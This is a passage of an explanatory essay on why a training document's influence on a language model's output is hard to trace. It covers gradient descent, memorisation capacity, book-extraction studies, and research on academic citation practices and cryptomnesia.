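# Why influence from a model's training data is hard to trace, and what that means for citation in research

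## How a source can reach a model's output

A language model is a computer system that generates text. Companies train it on an enormous collection of existing text, its training corpus, which includes web pages, books, code and some of the scholarly literature. Everything the model writes depends on that corpus in some way, but nobody can trace most of its output back to particular documents. This is a problem for research because citation assumes that authors know what they drew on, and many researchers now write with these systems. A *Science Advances* study, mentioned in Times Higher Education's *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing*, estimated that at least 13.5 per cent of 2024 abstracts showed signs of language-model use.

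In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical case. Some writers ask ChatGPT to help with a scholarly essay. They enter fragments of an argument and get back a coherent paragraph, which they recognise as what they had been trying to say. They edit it lightly and keep it. Unknown to them, the paragraph's sequence of ideas closely tracks Smith (1975), an obscure paper that they have never read but that was in the training data. ChatGPT does not mention Smith, and the writers don't cite her because they have never heard of her.

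A scholar could also arrive at the same paragraph without ChatGPT. She finds Smith's paper in a library, fills two pages of a notebook with notes on it, writes to Smith about a step she can't follow, and gets a reply. If she then leaves Smith out of her references, that is a lapse, but anyone who cares enough can establish what happened from the notebook and letters. Smith's influence on her is legible, meaning that it left a record a person can check. In the ChatGPT case, any influence Smith had is diffuse. It consists of small changes to a very large set of numbers inside the model, and the same numbers also carry the effects of other texts.

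Influence between people is often hard to trace too. Earp and colleagues imagine a senior colleague who read Smith decades ago, forgot where the idea came from, and passes it on in conversation. A model can do this on a larger scale, and it adds a further doubt, because Smith's paper may not have influenced the output at all. A system with a good general grasp of a subject could produce her idea by coincidence, even if she had never written about it. Earp and colleagues think this is more likely for an obscure article than for a well-known paper in a niche field, and least likely for something like the Bible, which appears so often in training text that a model can recite it. A close match between the output and Smith's paper therefore doesn't establish that she had any influence, and much of the argument over whether the authors have wronged her depends on whether she did.

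### What training does to the weights

*Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the system picks a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The system repeats these steps a few hundred times to write a paragraph of an essay.

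A neural network produces the probabilities through a long calculation on the text so far and a fixed list of numbers called weights or parameters. A trained network differs from an untrained one of the same design only in its weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Training starts from weights that produce nonsense and corrects them. The system takes a passage from the corpus, predicts each next word, and compares the prediction with the word that really came next. A number called the loss measures the error: it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. If the right word was "all", at 0.44, the loss is about 0.82; at a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.11. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight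 went up a little. One gradient step moves every weight a short distance against its slope:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The right word becomes slightly more probable in that context, and training moves on to the next batch of text.

Nobody can follow this by hand for 405 billion weights, but it is possible for five. In *Stocastic Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, Jordan Boyd-Graber gives students a classifier, a much simpler system than a language model, which estimates the probability that a document belongs to a category. It has one weight for each of the letters A, B, C and D, and a fifth, the bias, that applies to every document. All five start at zero. Document 1 reads "A A A A B B B C" and belongs to the category; document 2 reads "B C C C D D D D" and doesn't. With a step size of 1, each letter's weight changes by the prediction error (the correct answer,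 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability) times the number of times that letter occurs in the document.

With all weights at zero, the classifier gives document 1 a probability of 0.5. The error is 0.5, so the weight for A rises by 4 × 0.5, the weight for B by 3 × 0.5, and so on. The new weights then give document 2 a probability of 0.97, which is badly wrong, so the second step moves the weights sharply in the opposite direction.

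| Weight | Change from document 1 | Change from document 2 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | +0.50 | −0.97 | −0.47 |
| A | +2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| B | +1.50 | −0.97 | 0.53 |
| C | +0.50 | −2.91 | −2.41 |
| D | 0 | −3.88 | −3.88 |

The weight for B ends at 0.53, and the finished classifier contains nothing else about B. Any number of other pairs of documents could have produced the same weight. Even on paper, the two documents' contributions don't separate cleanly, because how much one document changed a weight depended on what came before it. Without document 1, the classifier would have given document 2 a probability of 0.5, and document 2 would have lowered the weight for B by 0.5 instead of 0.97.

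A language model differs from this mainly in size. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt*, published a complete small model of the GPT family, the design behind ChatGPT, in 200 lines of Python. It learns to invent names from a list of 32,000 real ones. It has 4,192 weights, according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's guide, and trains for 1,000 steps on one name at a time, so most of the names on the list are never used. The loss starts at about 3.3, the value for a model that gives 27 possible characters equal probability, and falls to about 2.37. This means that the probability given to the correct next character rises from 1 in 27 to roughly 1 in 11. Any contribution a single name made to that improvement went into the same 4,192 weights as every other name's.

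OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes the same process, saying that training adjusts the parameters slightly and that the models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* calls the models "learning machines, not databases". This is a fair description of the mechanism, but a reader could easily infer too much from it, because models do sometimes reproduce training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI built a filter to block the regurgitation of protected books and news articles, which suggests that its models sometimes reproduced such text.

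All of this describes pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Jurafsky and Martin list three later stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests with good responses. Preference alignment shows it pairs of responses and shifts it towards the one that human or machine judges prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives it problems with checkable answers, many of them mathematical, and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. These stages change the same weights but use far less text. PyTorch's *A Primer on LLM Post-Training* (2025) puts instruction tuning at a few billion tokens at most, against trillions for pretraining. If Smith's paper went into the model directly, it most likely did so during pretraining, and later training altered the weights it had helped to set.

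Smith's idea could also have reached the model indirectly. Even if the developers never had her paper, they could have trained the model on text from another model whose developers did. Developers often have a model write its own training responses. The PyTorch primer, for example, describes generating about ten answers to a question and keeping the best. OpenAI also reports growing use of synthetic data, meaning training text that models generate. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of research on the origins of training data, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) warn that this practice adds a second layer of unknown sources.

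### Three routes and the records they leave

Earp and colleagues distinguish three ways Smith's idea could have got into the paragraph: the users supplied her text, the system looked it up, or the idea came from parametric memory, their term for what a model can produce from its weights alone.

Users may have supplied the source themselves, perhaps by pasting in Smith's article, or a later paper that discusses her, without reading it properly. The text is then part of the prompt, the input from which the model continues. A prompt does not change the model's weights, and, as Jurafsky and Martin note, whatever the model picked up from it is lost when the conversation ends. However, the provider keeps a log of the conversation, which people other than the user can sometimes obtain. In January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT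 logs to news organisations and other plaintiffs in a copyright case, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied. Bloomberg Law reported that in March a magistrate judge added 88 million output logs to those OpenAI had to hand over.

Such logs may not last. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI erases it within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Readers of the published essay normally can't see the logs either. A log can prove that Smith's text was in the input, but it can't prove that the paragraph would have been different without it. The notebook has the same limit. Still, proof of exposure together with a close match gives people definite evidence to argue from.

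Retrieval leaves a record of the same sort. The system fetches documents while it answers and places them in the model's input, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that it can show its user the passage an answer came from. They also reproduce the working of an agent, a model that can call other programs, when it is asked what else can control the program that the Apple Remote was originally designed for. The agent searches for "Apple Remote" and gets back a passage naming the Front Row media program. It searches for "Front Row", finds no such page, tries "Front Row (software)", and gets a passage that mentions the answer, keyboard function keys. The text of the run includes every query and every passage, so if one of those passages had been Smith's, a user could have reached her name with a click.

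When a model searches the web, the product determines whether the user sees which pages it fetched. The Social Science Research Council's *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) analysed about 14,000 real conversations with models in search mode. Google's Gemini cited nothing in 92 per cent of its answers, and Perplexity's Sonar visited almost a dozen pages on average but cited only some of them. Those figures describe products from early 2025 or before, and search tools have changed a lot since. Where a system fetched pages but didn't show them, its makers could fix the problem with better software, because the information exists.

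Without a search tool, a model answers from parametric memory, the information held in its weights. It can correctly say where the Louvre is because many texts about the Louvre have shaped those weights. But the weights do not link back to the training data by default, as Hohensinner and colleagues observe, and an example from Jurafsky and Martin shows how little a link to a single document might mean. When a model completes a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* with "Charles" and then "Darwin", no single document is the source. Many books and web pages about Darwin contribute, and so do questions about other authors, such as who wrote *The Dream of the Red Chamber*, from which the model could learn that a name follows an authorship question.

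Smith's distinctive argument might be easier to trace than a fact that everybody repeats, but an investigator would have little to examine. The weights hold only the net result of training, and the training corpus is mostly out of reach. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which the company publishes under state law, describes datasets of trillions of tokens by broad kinds of source, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Smith can't use it to find out whether her paper is among them. Even if she learned that the model had trained on her paper, that would be equally true of every paragraph the model has written, on any subject, so it wouldn't link her paper to a particular text, whereas a chat log at least links a text to one conversation.

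The investigator could also ask the model for its source, and it will often give one. But the model produces the reference by predicting words, as it produced the paragraph, and Nature (2026) describes a growing problem with academic references that do not exist. Analysts who examined almost 18,000 papers from three computer-science conferences found that references nobody could trace to a real publication had become much more common. Even a real reference would show only that a relevant paper exists, not that the paragraph came from it.

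In practice, a single output can draw on both training data and retrieved pages. A current system may run ten searches and still take the central idea of a paragraph from its weights, using the fetched pages for detail. The search log will then look complete even though the source that mattered most is missing from it.

The technical question is whether anyone can start from a paragraph that came out of parametric memory and show, with evidence, which training documents made it come out that way. If nobody can, or only in special cases, scholars face the question of what citation should do instead. That question is hard partly because citation may never have done quite what the Smith case requires. 4gravitons' *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025), a physicist's blog post, argues that academic references mainly record priority, or who published an idea first, and make little attempt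 to record provenance, the path by which the idea reached the page.

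## What citations in human research do and do not record

Physicists named Yang–Mills theory after Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills, who published it first. The 4gravitons post uses the theory to show that priority and provenance can belong to different people. Wolfgang Pauli seems to have had the idea earlier and done most of the key calculations, but he didn't publish because it seemed to him that the theory couldn't describe the real world. There is some evidence that Yang had read a letter from Pauli on the topic. If he had, the provenance of the idea goes back to Pauli, but Yang and Mills still have priority.

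The blogger infers that academia generally works this way from what happens when a reference is missing. Authors who leave out the paper that first published an idea can expect emails asking for a citation, and referees may ask for one too. They will probably hear nothing about omitting a later source that helped them, unless they used something original to it, such as its notation. Authors can record where their ideas came from in the acknowledgements, where they thank colleagues for helpful discussions, but nobody lists those thanks on a CV, and hiring committees don't count them.

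This is one physicist's account of citation customs, and some of the blog's readers disagreed with it. One wrote that the main purpose of a reference is to help readers understand the topic, which often means citing a clear review article instead of the original paper. Another thought that science has better reason to track where an idea came from than who had it first, because people work back through references to understand it. This reader quoted Leibniz, who wanted the true origins of inventions known partly so that others could learn the art of discovery from them.

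*Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) lists verification, credit and provenance as functions of a scholarly citation. Two others are establishing priority and giving readers background. A single reference often serves several of these functions, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose the writers who used ChatGPT came across Smith's paper after finishing their essay and added a reference to it.

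| Function | What the reference is for | Would a late reference to Smith serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Readers can check a claim against a source | Yes, if her paper supports the claim |
| Background | Readers can find what they need to follow the work | Yes, if her paper explains the topic well |
| Priority | Readers learn who published the idea first | Yes, if nobody published it before her |
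| Credit | A scholar gets recognition for her work | Yes, whether or not the writers owed her anything |
| Provenance | Readers learn where the idea came from | Only if it did come from her, which the writers don't know |

What happened inside ChatGPT matters only for provenance, and for credit if credit means acknowledging work that influenced the paper. The writers could have served the other purposes of citation by finding Smith through an ordinary literature search and citing her properly.

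### Debts and persuasion

Many scholars think of credit as repaying a debt. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known version of this view. In a 1979 passage quoted in Nicolaisen's *Citation Analysis*, he wrote that references guide readers to sources and also repay intellectual debts "in the only form in which this can be done", by openly acknowledging them. Scientists give their findings away by publishing them, and get recognition in return. Merton thought that professional training and peer review made authors generally acknowledge their debts. If so, a paper's reference list should come fairly close to a list of its influences.

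Merton also described an exception, obliteration by incorporation. An idea can become so well established that people use it without citing its source, and eventually without knowing the source. Todd Carpenter, who runs an American information standards body, gives a similar example in The Scholarly Kitchen. Most people can connect Einstein with E = mc², but few could name the 1905 paper that scholars usually cite for it, and that paper doesn't put forward the formula.

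Blechinger (2026), in *Probabilistic Obliteration and Formulaic Fabrication*, applies Merton's term "obliteration" to language models, arguing that training obliterates the human authors whose work the models draw on. The comparison is loose, because Merton was describing ideas that lose their author once everybody has taken them up, whereas Smith's paper could lose its author in training even if hardly anybody had read it.

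Another sociologist, Nigel Gilbert, offered the main rival to Merton's view in a 1977 article, "Referencing as Persuasion". Gilbert argued that authors pick references that will help convince their readers, and may cite respected papers "in order to shine in their reflected glory" even when those papers have little to do with the work. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) calls this rhetorical citing and points out that it doesn't require the cited paper to have influenced anyone; in the extreme case, the author may not have read it.

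A small survey by the information scientist Terrence Brooks, described by Nicolaisen, gives Gilbert some support. Brooks asked 26 researchers at the University of Iowa to rate seven possible motives for including each of about 900 references. Persuasion was the most common motive and giving credit the least important. But about 70 per cent of the references had more than one motive, and the respondents probably took "persuasiveness" to mean helping to build a case. A paper that changed an author's mind is likely to help build a case too, so persuasion and influence are compatible.

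The evidence is weaker for the more cynical version of the theory, in which authors cite famous names to borrow authority. Henk Moed and Eugene Garfield reasoned that if this were the main motive, authors with room for only a few references would keep the famous ones. But in the four fields they studied, the shorter the reference list, the smaller the share of authoritative papers in it. Citing people purely as a social favour also seems rare. In Milard's study of 32 French chemists, summarised in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), only 20 of 1,410 references were purely social.

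### How much influence reaches the reference list

In *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986), two biologists, Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, tried to measure how much of the influence on a paper its references capture. Neither theory includes such an estimate. According to Nicolaisen, they chose 15 papers at random in the history of genetics, a subject they said they knew, read them for signs of earlier work, and reconstructed the reference lists the papers should have had. They estimated that covering the influences evident in the text would have taken at least 719 references. The papers had 216, or 30 per cent of that. The most thorough paper cited 64 per cent of its influences, and at least one had no references.

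In *Validation of Citation Analysis*, Garfield (1997), who created the citation index that most such research relies on, accused the MacRobertses of relying on "personal subjective judgment" and of repeating an irrelevant truism, that papers don't reflect all their historical influences. The complaint about judgement is fair. Two other experts might have counted well above or below 719, since there is no agreed point at which an influence becomes too old or too small to list. But the truism is relevant to someone in Smith's position. Defenders of citation analysis usually reply that references are a good indicator of influence in the aggregate, even though individual lists are incomplete. That may be good enough for comparing journals or fields, but it doesn't help to establish whether one paper influenced one essay.

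The MacRobertses looked for influences that authors hadn't cited. Authors also cite works that had little influence on them, and there is much better evidence for this. For *Status drives how we cite* (2020), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues emailed 63,049 researchers who had published papers in 2015 and asked each about two works in their own reference lists. Of these, 9,380 responded, rating 17,154 references from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the paper would have been very similar without the reference, a 2 that the reference had influenced a small part, such as a sentence or two in the discussion, and a 5 that it had motivated the entire project. Respondents gave 54 per cent of the references a 1 or a 2.

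In an older study, which Nicolaisen also covers, Moravcsik and Murugesan used a different method and got a broadly similar result. They classified 706 references in 30 physics articles and judged 41 per cent to be perfunctory.

The timing of discovery helps explain these figures. Authors in the survey had found about 58 per cent of their references before the project began or early in the work. They found the rest during the analysis, while drafting, or in peer review, after they had made most of the important choices. On average, their knowledge of a reference and its influence on them were each about one point lower if they had discovered it while finalising the paper than if they had known it before they started.

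References to highly cited papers were also more likely to have had a major influence. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated the chance at 6.2 per cent for a paper with a single citation, 15.6 per cent for one with 1,000, and 20.6 per cent for one with 10,000. This may be partly because citation counts affect how good people think a paper is. In an experiment within the survey, the researchers showed some respondents each reference's citation count. Seeing the counts lowered their opinion of papers in the less-cited half and had no substantial effect on their opinion of the others. If Smith's paper is as obscure as the example supposes, even a human author who cited it would probably not have learned much from it.

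Only about 15 per cent of the people emailed reached the end of the survey, and to give a rating of 1, they had to guess how their own paper would have turned out without a particular source. The survey also did not cover sources that authors had used but not cited. Still, I give it more weight than the MacRobertses' count because it is far larger and its respondents had done the research themselves.

 

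Nearly half of the references in the survey had at least a moderate influence on the work, so reference lists do record a good deal of provenance. But readers can't tell which references those are, or what is missing. Together, the two studies suggest that 4gravitons goes a little too far in saying that publishing norms make essentially no effort to track provenance.

### Citing without reading

Authors sometimes cite papers they never opened. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, used misprints to estimate how often this happens. They looked for errors, such as a wrong page number, in the 4,300 citations to a famous 1973 physics paper. They found 196 misprinted references but only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times. They inferred that most of the authors whose references had misprints had copied them, error included, from someone else's list.

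Each distinct misprint must have started with somebody, and that person may have been working from the original. Everyone who repeated it was copying. So at most 45 of the 196, or 23 per cent, had consulted the original. Some people presumably made new errors while copying, so the two researchers also built a model. In it, each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper, reads the original with probability R, and otherwise copies. In either case there is a small chance of a fresh misprint. If N is the number of citations, T the number with misprints and D the number of distinct misprints, the model gives:

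R = (D ÷ T) × (N − T) ÷ (N − D)

With the numbers above, R is about 0.22, or 0.17 after allowing for the likelihood that the first citation was correct. The headline estimate is that about 20 per cent of citing authors read the original.

The 20 per cent estimate needs some care. Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of two people independently making the same page-number error at one in ten thousand, but a four-digit number with one wrong digit can take only 36 forms, and some slips are more common than others. A few of the repeats could be coincidence, though 78 copies of one misprint are hard to explain that way. A bigger problem is that someone can read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from a colleague's list, which Simkin and Roychowdhury think is rare. They also count as a "reader" anyone who checked the reference against the original or a reliable database, so the 20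 per cent is an estimate of how many people did that.

Other evidence also suggests that people copy citations, but it doesn't establish how often. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, report that most misprints in citations to twelve well-known papers were also repeats. An earlier study by Broadus, which they discuss in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, found a lower rate of copying. Of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and an article whose title the book had misquoted, 34 repeated the book's mistake. In *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), 11 per cent of respondents admitted to copying citations from another reference list without reading the papers. People may be reluctant to admit this, so the true share could well be higher.

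### Sources that people forget

In the cases so far, authors knew, or could have known, what they had read, but sometimes an author doesn't realize that an idea came from someone else. The forgetful senior colleague in Earp and colleagues' example mistakes a remembered idea for his or her own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia.

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy began the experimental study of cryptomnesia in 1989. Participants took turns in a group naming members of a category. Later, each had to recall the items they had contributed, then think of new ones that nobody had mentioned. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) recounts that people offered other participants' items at above-chance rates in both tasks. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives the rate as 3 to 9 per cent.

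Part of this may come from the design. Brown and Murphy required participants to recall as many items as they had produced, so people who ran out may have filled the gaps with guesses, or with items they knew were someone else's. But many later experiments have found the same effect, and it persists when researchers offer rewards for avoiding it. The rate also depends heavily on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a computer partner to search for words in puzzles, and they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had.

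None of these figures can be taken as a rate among scholars. One group of researchers quoted in The Psychologist makes this point about their own experiments, noting that people in real life rarely take turns producing ideas while expecting a memory test afterwards, and that they may care more about who thought of what.

Hollins and colleagues found that people asked to recall a partner's ideas mistakenly included their own more often than they included the partner's ideas when asked to recall their own. This suggests that cryptomnesia, or mistaking someone else's idea for one's own, is not simply self-serving. The finding fits the explanation favoured in *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, that people make errors in source monitoring, the process of judging where a memory came from. Someone can remember an idea well and still be wrong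 about its origin. An honest scholar who says "I thought of that myself" may therefore be mistaken, and citation rules cannot correct that mistake.

### How far a person's influences can be checked

The experimenters could spot these mistakes because they had a record of who had said what. Outside the laboratory, records are patchier, but they often exist. The MacRobertses were sceptical about reference lists but thought it possible to find out what had influenced a piece of research. Their advice, which Nicolaisen quotes, was to go to the laboratory, stay close to the scientist, examine the notebooks and pay attention to what the scientist reads. This is far too much work for most papers, but it might be worth doing for a serious dispute. Historians do something similar when they use letters to work out what Yang knew of Pauli's result.

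An investigator can also ask the author, and compare the answer with notes, letters and the sources themselves. The answer is evidence, but Nicolaisen warns that people are often partly unaware of why they cited one source and not another, and the memory experiments are another reason for caution. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that researchers read relatively few papers, and even fewer carefully. So if a scholar's argument closely resembles Smith's, there are fairly few places where she could have met it, and someone could check most of them.

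The same investigation can't show whether Smith's paper shaped the paragraph in the ChatGPT essay. The writers can truthfully say they never read her paper, and their notes would support them, but any influence would have come through the model's training.

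## How training spreads a document's effect across the weights

Suppose Smith's paper was in the training corpus and is about 10,000 tokens long. During pretraining, the system puts it into a batch with hundreds of other documents, perhaps 4 million tokens in all. The system then calculates the paper's slope for each weight.

In Boyd-Graber's five-weight classifier, a document with no letter A left the weight for A unchanged. In a language model, a document leaves very few weights unchanged. Every prediction uses the full depth of the network, and a small change to almost any weight would alter the result slightly. Some large models send each token through only some of their components, but the tokens of a 10,000-token paper will together still pass through most of them. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Smith's paper therefore produces hundreds of billions of slopes, nearly all of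 them very small.

Before adjusting the weights, the system averages those slopes with the slopes from the rest of the batch. Smith's paper makes up one part in 400 of the whole batch. If her paper's slope for one weight is −0.8 and the average for everything else is +0.1, the average over the whole batch is about +0.098. Her paper alone would raise the weight, but the batch average lowers it, by about 2 per cent less than if her paper had been left out.

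A run of 15 trillion tokens contains nearly 4 million such steps, and every later step changes the same weights again. Batches that include papers on Smith's subject may push the weights further in the direction her paper did. Most batches are on other subjects, and their changes gradually overwrite those from her paper. By the end, each weight is its random starting value plus millions of these small changes, so no weight belongs to Smith's paper or any other single document. The model uses the same weights whether it is writing about ethics or football.

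### Why the order of the documents matters

A document's effect depends on what the model was trained on before it, so even someone with a complete log of training couldn't work out Smith's contribution by adding up her paper's share of the weight changes. Reversing the order of two documents can change the result a lot. When the classifier was trained on document 1 first, the weight for B ended at 0.53 and the bias at −0.47. With document 2 first and the same step size, the weight for B ends at 2.41 and the bias at +0.47. Most developers of language models also use an optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's step according to that weight's recent slopes, so the batches just before Smith's paper have a further effect on how far it moves the weights.

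Developers usually shrink the step size as training goes on, which makes a document's effect harder still to trace. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers placed single copies of documents at known points in the training of OLMo 2, a model whose corpus is public, and tracked how much each copy helped the model predict that document. The effect was close to zero before the copy arrived, jumped when it did, and then faded. At most 68 per cent of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39 per cent after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19 per cent after 12,000 to 16,000. These are upper limits because the researchers had saved versions of the model only from every 1,000 updates, so they missed the true peak.

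The fading curves show that a document's effect weakens as training continues, yet documents from early in the run affected the finished model about as much as documents from much later. An early document's effect has longer to fade, but the document also arrives when the training steps are larger, and these two factors seem to offset each other. This explanation isn't certain, because a document's position in the run also determined the mix of data around it, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of position from the effect of the mix.

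Earlier studies disagree about whether a document's place in the training order affects how strong a trace it leaves. *Pythia* (2023) found that the passages its models could reproduce word for word were spread evenly through training, contrary to its hypothesis that later text would be easier to reproduce. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) found that the last batches left the strongest trace in the same family of models. These results conflict less than they seem to, because *Pythia* counted only exact reproduction, which misses weaker effects, and the flat trend in OLMo 2 covers only the first 90 per cent of the run. A document seen near the very end of training probably leaves a stronger trace. Earlier in the run, a document's position is a poor guide to how much of its effect will last.

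### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, put a number on the total. They trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Nothing in one random sequence helps to predict another, so a model can do well only by storing them. Each token carries 11 bits of information, which makes 704 bits per sequence. The researchers then worked out how much more briefly they could encode the dataset with the trained model's help:

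bits memorised = bits needed without the model − bits needed with the model

As the dataset grew, the number of bits a model memorised rose and then levelled off. The limit was proportional to the model's size, at about 3.6 bits per weight.

The arithmetic for real models is simple. Take one with 8 billion weights and another with 405 billion, each trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| | 8 billion weights | 405 billion weights |
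|---|---|---|
| Total capacity at 3.6 bits per weight | 28.8 billion bits (3.6 GB) | 1.46 trillion bits (182 GB) |
| Average share per training token | 0.0019 bits | 0.097 bits |
| Average share for a 10,000-token paper | 19 bits | 970 bits |

In plain text, 19 bits is about two letters and 970 bits is about 120 characters, or roughly twenty words. Hohensinner and colleagues report that one web dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes up 44 terabytes, about 12,000 times the capacity of the smaller model.

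The 3.6 figure is uncertain because Morris and colleagues derived it from models with at most 20 million weights, and applying it to 405 billion extrapolates far beyond that range. Other methods give lower numbers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts, and a similar random-data test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8. At 0.8 bits per weight, Smith's average share in the larger model falls to a little over 200 bits. Under all of these estimates, a model can retain only a tiny fraction of its training data.

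This limit applies to information specific to particular texts. For real text, Morris and colleagues compared each model with a reference model trained on much more data. They excluded anything the reference model could predict equally well, which they call generalisation. A model that already has the vocabulary and background of Smith's field might need very few extra bits to store her idea, so the limit doesn't show that her idea is missing.

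The limit may help explain why influence is diffuse. In these experiments, models began to do better on new text at about the point where the training data exceeded their capacity. Morris and colleagues mention one theory, that a model without space to store each text separately has to share information between texts. They also predict that once a corpus has 100 or more tokens per weight, nobody can tell from the model's loss alone whether an average document was in it. The 8-billion-weight model in the table was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight.

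### When the wording survives

Models store text very unevenly, so an average share is a poor guide to any particular work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a corpus of nearly 200,000 torrented books that several developers are known to have used. Every ten characters through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would get all 50 right only 0.5 per cent of the time. The researchers counted any probability above 0.1 per cent as extraction, meaning that the model can reproduce the text.

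Most models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. For Llama 3.1 70B, the extraction rate over random passages from Books3 was about 0.6 per cent. The same model could reproduce passages covering about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. Cooper and colleagues got it to write out nearly all of the Harry Potter book by starting from only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and inserting the chapter headings as they went.

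Repetition is the best-understood reason for such differences. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), a model's memory of a passage declined towards a floor instead of vanishing, and the floor was higher for larger models and for passages the researchers had repeated. Popular books are repeated often because people quote them all over the web. But *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) followed one model through training and found that heavily duplicated passages made up a shrinking share of what it had memorised, so there must be other causes. For example, some passages may follow a template the model has learned. Cooper and colleagues say the reasons are not fully understood.

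Repetition also makes it harder to tell which document a memorised passage came from. As a check, the researchers tested Phi 4, a model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could reproduce four short passages, all famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Phi 4 had almost certainly learned them from other sources. Word-for-word reproduction is the strongest evidence of influence that a model's output can provide, but it may not show which document supplied the words.

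Distinctiveness also matters because a model can produce a short or common phrase without having memorised it. Claims of extraction usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested this by comparing Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's corpus with similar passages from articles that appeared after its training. The model correctly continued 7.5 per cent of the training passages for 10 tokens, but also about 1.8 per cent of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. Over 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 per cent and 0.04 per cent, and the 0.04 per cent came from one passage that turned out not to be new.

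Text can also leave a definite trace in the weights without ever appearing in an output. The same researchers compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author that could not have been in Llama 3.1 70B's training data. They found that 68.5 per cent of the earlier book was more probable, given the preceding words, than anything comparable in the later one, which is good evidence that the model had memorised those passages. But only 12.3 per cent of the book was almost certain to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts, and extracting the most faintly memorised passages would take longer than the age of the universe.

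Smith's case is harder than any of these, because the ChatGPT paragraph follows her ideas without using her words. An extraction test would find nothing, but that wouldn't be evidence against her influence. Models do learn from paraphrase. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into a model's training, sometimes as exact duplicates and sometimes in different words. In both cases, the first exposure had the largest effect.

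Varied wording seems to help a model retain an idea. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model facts in a stream of twenty updates and then tested it on the earlier ones. When they taught each fact by repeating a single statement, the model failed every strict question about 54 of the facts, and about two-thirds of its wrong answers contained material from a later fact. The number of facts it failed completely was only three when it learned from varied examples. An idea that many authors restate is therefore more likely to survive in the weights, but several of those authors' texts might each have been enough to put it there.

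### Influence at second hand

A review article might summarise a scholar's argument in two sentences and cite her, and a lecturer might then put the summary into course notes without the citation. A model could then learn her argument from the notes alone. Conversations with chatbots could have the same effect. If another scholar explains an unpublished argument to a chatbot, and the company removes the names and later trains on the conversation, the argument enters the training data without the scholar's name.

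In these cases, the idea at least appears in the training text, where someone could find it. With distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher), it may not. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes two versions of distillation. In one, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it. In the other, the student writes the text, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In this second version, whatever the student learns from the teacher comes through those probabilities.

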